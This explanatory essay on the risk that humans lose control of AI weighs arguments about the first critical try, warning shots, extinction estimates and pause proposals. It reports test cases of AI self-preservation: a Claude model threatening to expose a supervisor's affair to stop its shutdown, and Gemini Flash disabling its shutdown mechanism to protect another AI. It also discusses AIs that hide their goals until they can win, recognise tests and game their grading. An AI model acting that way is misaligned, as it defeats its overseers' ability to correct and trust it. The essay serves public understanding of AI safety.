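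Two other experiments are harder to explain as confusion about a task. In a 2025 test, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In the study where models protected a fellow AI, the AI Risk Network reports that Gemini Flash disabled its own shutdown mechanism 99% of the time with another AI present and 2% of the time alone. The University of California researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that models may be copying a human instinct to protect others, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm". Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this well, since saving another model did nothing obvious for the task, and the behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a goal that nobody chose.

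### The mainstream assessment

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts helped write, takes loss of control seriously but does not treat it as the expected result. It too uses the term only for cases in which people have no clear way to regain control. The report judged in February that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this, but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

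Experts disagree most about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Some consider it implausible, others think it likely, and others give it a modest chance but want precautions because the harm could be so great. They disagree partly about how capable AI will become and how soon, and partly about whether very capable systems would try to undermine human control. Experiments on weaker models can't settle that second question.

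## Is there only one attempt, and is extinction the default?

Researchers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to take over. The claim that people get only one attempt is largely that those experiments can teach them little. Zafiris's comparison with the dot-com crash is a fairly mild version, because it allows that people might recover from a failure. In Yudkowsky's stricter version, from his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), alignment has to work on the first critical try.

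Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that testing won't help enough. Researchers learn about alignment before any AI can overpower people, and have to apply what they learned to an AI that can. A weak AI may behave well because it has the goals its makers intended, or because it would gain nothing by misbehaving, and tests may not show which. Once it is strong enough to take over, only the right goals protect anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't repair after it has left.

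A guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI describes a similar decision before the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. So people can get something right on the only attempt if they have a theory they trust. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, and researchers can't calculate from a model's billions of parameters what it will do in a new situation.

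### Learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he disagreed that they can't learn from earlier experiments and failures, because researchers can produce small-scale alignment failures on purpose and see which remedies work. Christiano thought the harder problem was institutional, because nothing forces a company to understand its current system before building the next one.

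Clara Collier made a related objection in her 2025 review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She thought its argument relied on a sudden jump in capability that Yudkowsky and Soares did too little to defend. If AI improves gradually, each system resembles the one before it, and people can learn from its faults when building the next. In his review, the philosopher William MacAskill also objected to the assumed jump. He expected AI systems slightly weaker than the ones people were worried about to help a lot with alignment.

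Max Harms of MIRI replied to Collier that the argument doesn't depend on a jump in capability. Even with smooth growth, some system will be the first that could take over, and nobody will have seen how an AI behaves in that position. This is true, but the last safe system could still be a good guide to the first dangerous one. If they are nearly identical, most of what worked on one should work on the other. The exception is an AI that is waiting for its chance, which could behave well through any number of small steps and then stop doing so. So the disagreement is mainly about whether AIs will hide their goals in this way, and whether researchers could catch them. Models have become better at recognising tests since Christiano wrote, which strengthens Yudkowsky and Soares's case.

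If METR's trend holds, the length of task that AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year. Even though this growth is gradual, with no sudden jump, a safety team that needs a year to understand one model will finish long after its successors are in use.

### Would a disaster change policy?

Aeroplanes became safe partly because investigators studied crashes. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said AI might be different in a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. A misaligned AI might work against the people trying to deal with it, while a crashed plane stays where it is. He thinks an engineered virus is a better comparison because it gets harder to contain as it spreads.

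A warning shot might still move governments to act. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares expect any warning shot to come from an AI much less intelligent than the kind they fear, so people could easily draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and they had to hurry to build better AI for defence.

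MIRI thinks it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response. An event would have to come early enough, surprise people, and lead them to blame AI and want less of it. A pandemic started with AI's help would certainly get attention, but scientists still can't agree where COVID-19 came from, and proving AI's role in a new outbreak would be even harder. Cyberattacks are easier to trace, but the natural response is to buy AI for defence. Public alarm also depends more on how disruptive an attack is than on how technically serious it is. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of fuel in the United States without damaging any equipment, while more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid made little impression abroad.

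A convincing warning shot may also come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a forum post from April 2024, defines a convincing warning shot as one that makes more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. When its author asked one researcher what it would take, the answer was an AI seizing control of a data centre, by which time it would probably be too late.

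Carlsmith thinks people are less likely to be taken by surprise than to know there is a serious problem and carry on, much as governments did too little about future pandemics after COVID-19. The attack on Hugging Face fits this so far, because it was sudden and clearly the work of AI, yet companies have since released stronger models. But several smaller shocks, with enough time between them, might together change policy even if none could alone.

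### From losing control to extinction

If the first critical try fails, the result could be an AI takeover, permanent disempowerment or extinction. In a takeover, AI seizes power from people. If people never get it back, they are permanently disempowered, though they might live comfortably. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could permanently lose power without a takeover. Extinction means nobody is left. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of one in which most people die at 11%, so he thought a takeover was about as likely as not to kill most people.

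The argument that extinction is the default starts from the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can serve almost any goal. As a small-scale example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess program maximises, the same search will find the worst moves as skilfully as it found the best. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and want to do it. That would protect people only if there were moral truths that an AI could discover and if knowing them would motivate it, though many clever people do things they know are wrong.

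But the thesis concerns only what is possible, and a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is possible too. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect one with other goals. Carlsmith offers two, both about training. Developers often reward a model when a person rates its answer highly, but a much more capable system could earn the same rating by deceiving or manipulating that person. Training also selects systems that score well, and these may not want to score well. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people care about things like sex, food and status, and use birth control. The analogy is loose because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and change course, but it shows that a selection process can produce minds with goals other than the one it selects for.

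### Does counting show that AI's goals will be wrong?

These reasons show that training could go wrong. Some writers have tried to show that it probably will by counting the goals that would lead an AI to behave well during training. There are a great many, because an AI with almost any long-term aim could pretend to cooperate until it was free. Few of them are the goals its makers intended, so these writers conclude that training will probably produce one of the others.

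In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network must answer yes or no to 20 questions, and its developers train it on ten of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one is entirely right. If each way were equally likely, the network would on average get half of the new questions right, no better than tossing a coin. Real networks do much better, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Counting every possible solution as equally likely is therefore a poor guide to what training produces. This is also a problem for Krakovna and Kramar's argument about shutdown, which relies on a similar count.

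Evan Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's parameters rather than its possible answers. Simple solutions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, which explains why networks learn and allows a better counting argument. But that argument depends on whether the intended goals are simpler, in this sense, than the goals of an AI that only pretends to share them, and nobody knows whether they are. Belrose and Pope's objection succeeds against the crude count, but it doesn't show that training will give an AI the right goals.

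### Would an indifferent AI kill everyone?

In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares describes human deaths as a side effect of an indifferent AI's use of resources. For example, if it built enough factories and power stations, their waste heat could make the planet too hot for people.

Christiano has argued that even a misaligned AI might care about people slightly, and that this could be enough for it to spare them because doing so would take so few of its resources. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone.

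Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that an AI won't spare Earth just because doing so would mean giving up only a tiny share of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he put at $170 billion, would be about $77, and Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can afford it. This is a good argument against expecting an indifferent AI to spare people because it would lose little by doing so. It doesn't answer Christiano, because he supposes that the AI cares a little, and rich people do give money to strangers and nature reserves they care a little about.

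Sparing people would be much riskier for the AI during a struggle for control, when they might still switch it off or build a rival. An AI that cared about people slightly could kill a great many of them at that stage, and would then have less reason to harm the survivors. The thing it cared about might also only resemble people as they are now. So extinction is a real possibility after a takeover, but it is less certain than permanent disempowerment, and "default" is too strong a word unless one is confident that the AI wouldn't care at all. Shapira also claims, in *Will AI actually destroy humanity?*, that the outcome would be lethal even if people aligned the first superintelligences, which is not one of the channel's premises.

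### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability in April 2021, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI that can outdo the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, can plan, and understands how power would help its plans. AI could meet this description without being superintelligent. The channel gives no probabilities, so the last column matches his premises to the channel's argument only roughly.

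| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Product so far | Closest step in the channel's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | People will build AI far smarter than themselves |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | The same |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | Its goals will not reliably be ours |
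| Unsafe systems fail after deployment and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | None |
| The failures grow until all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | The smarter side decides, people can't control it, and nobody gets to try again |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Extinction is the default |

The result is about 5%. By the time of his talk, Carlsmith had raised it to "something above 10%", mostly because he had become more worried about the second to fifth premises. He didn't consider the figure robust, and said it could reach 40% or more in some moods and fall quite low in others.

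The channel's argument is about what happens if work on AI continues, so it takes the first two premises for granted. This looks more reasonable now than it did in 2021, because companies already sell AI agents that carry out long plans. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others alone roughly doubles Carlsmith's original result, to 10%. The channel would also have to put the third, fourth and fifth premises near 100% for disaster to be the default. At 95% each, with the first two still at 100%, the result is 81%. Carlsmith and the channel therefore differ mostly over how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a failure from spreading.

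MIRI says that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response soon. Getting 90% from six premises requires an average probability of more than 98% for each. That makes MIRI's position look overconfident, but Carlsmith warns that someone reluctant to be confident about any premise will get a low answer just by dividing the argument into more of them. His final premise also covers any existential catastrophe, so the probability of extinction alone should be lower than his total.

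### More recent estimates

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. Some people close to the work now give much higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, according to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*.

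Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His warning deserves attention because he had earlier argued against Yudkowsky that people could learn a lot before the first critical try. But he was warning of takeover rather than extinction, and in 2023 he thought a takeover had about an even chance of killing most people.

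These figures cover different outcomes and periods and rest on different assumptions about policy, so one can't average them. There is also no record of past cases to check them against. Other critics reject the whole scenario. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls it a persistent science fiction trope and disputes that systems like ChatGPT are close to a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence.

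### Pause or pacing

Zafiris doubts that AI companies will slow down by themselves. According to The AI Risk Network, when Anthropic raised money at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars, he said that such a valuation creates enormous pressure to ship faster and leave safety until after the next milestone. The show has been sympathetic to a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific proof of safety and public consent, and the notes to The AI Risk Network's *The Letter That Could Rewrite the Future of AI* (2025) describe the call as a turning point.

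*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist", but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement from MIRI that would halt dangerous advances and let people keep using current, safe AI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040.

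AI companies have moved towards slowing down, but not towards a halt. In January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would be willing to slow or pause if everyone else did, according to The AI Risk Network's *They Know This Is Dangerous... And They're Still Racing* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it isn't an example of a warning shot working. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

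On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

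A better measure would not solve the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares raise. OpenAI's plan works only if companies can tell from tests on their current systems whether their safeguards will hold on a stronger one. If Christiano was right in 2022 about how much people can learn from weaker systems, stopping at each limit would give researchers time to learn it. But if a misaligned AI would behave well until it could win, it could pass every test up to the last limit, and the company would have no evidence that it should stop there.
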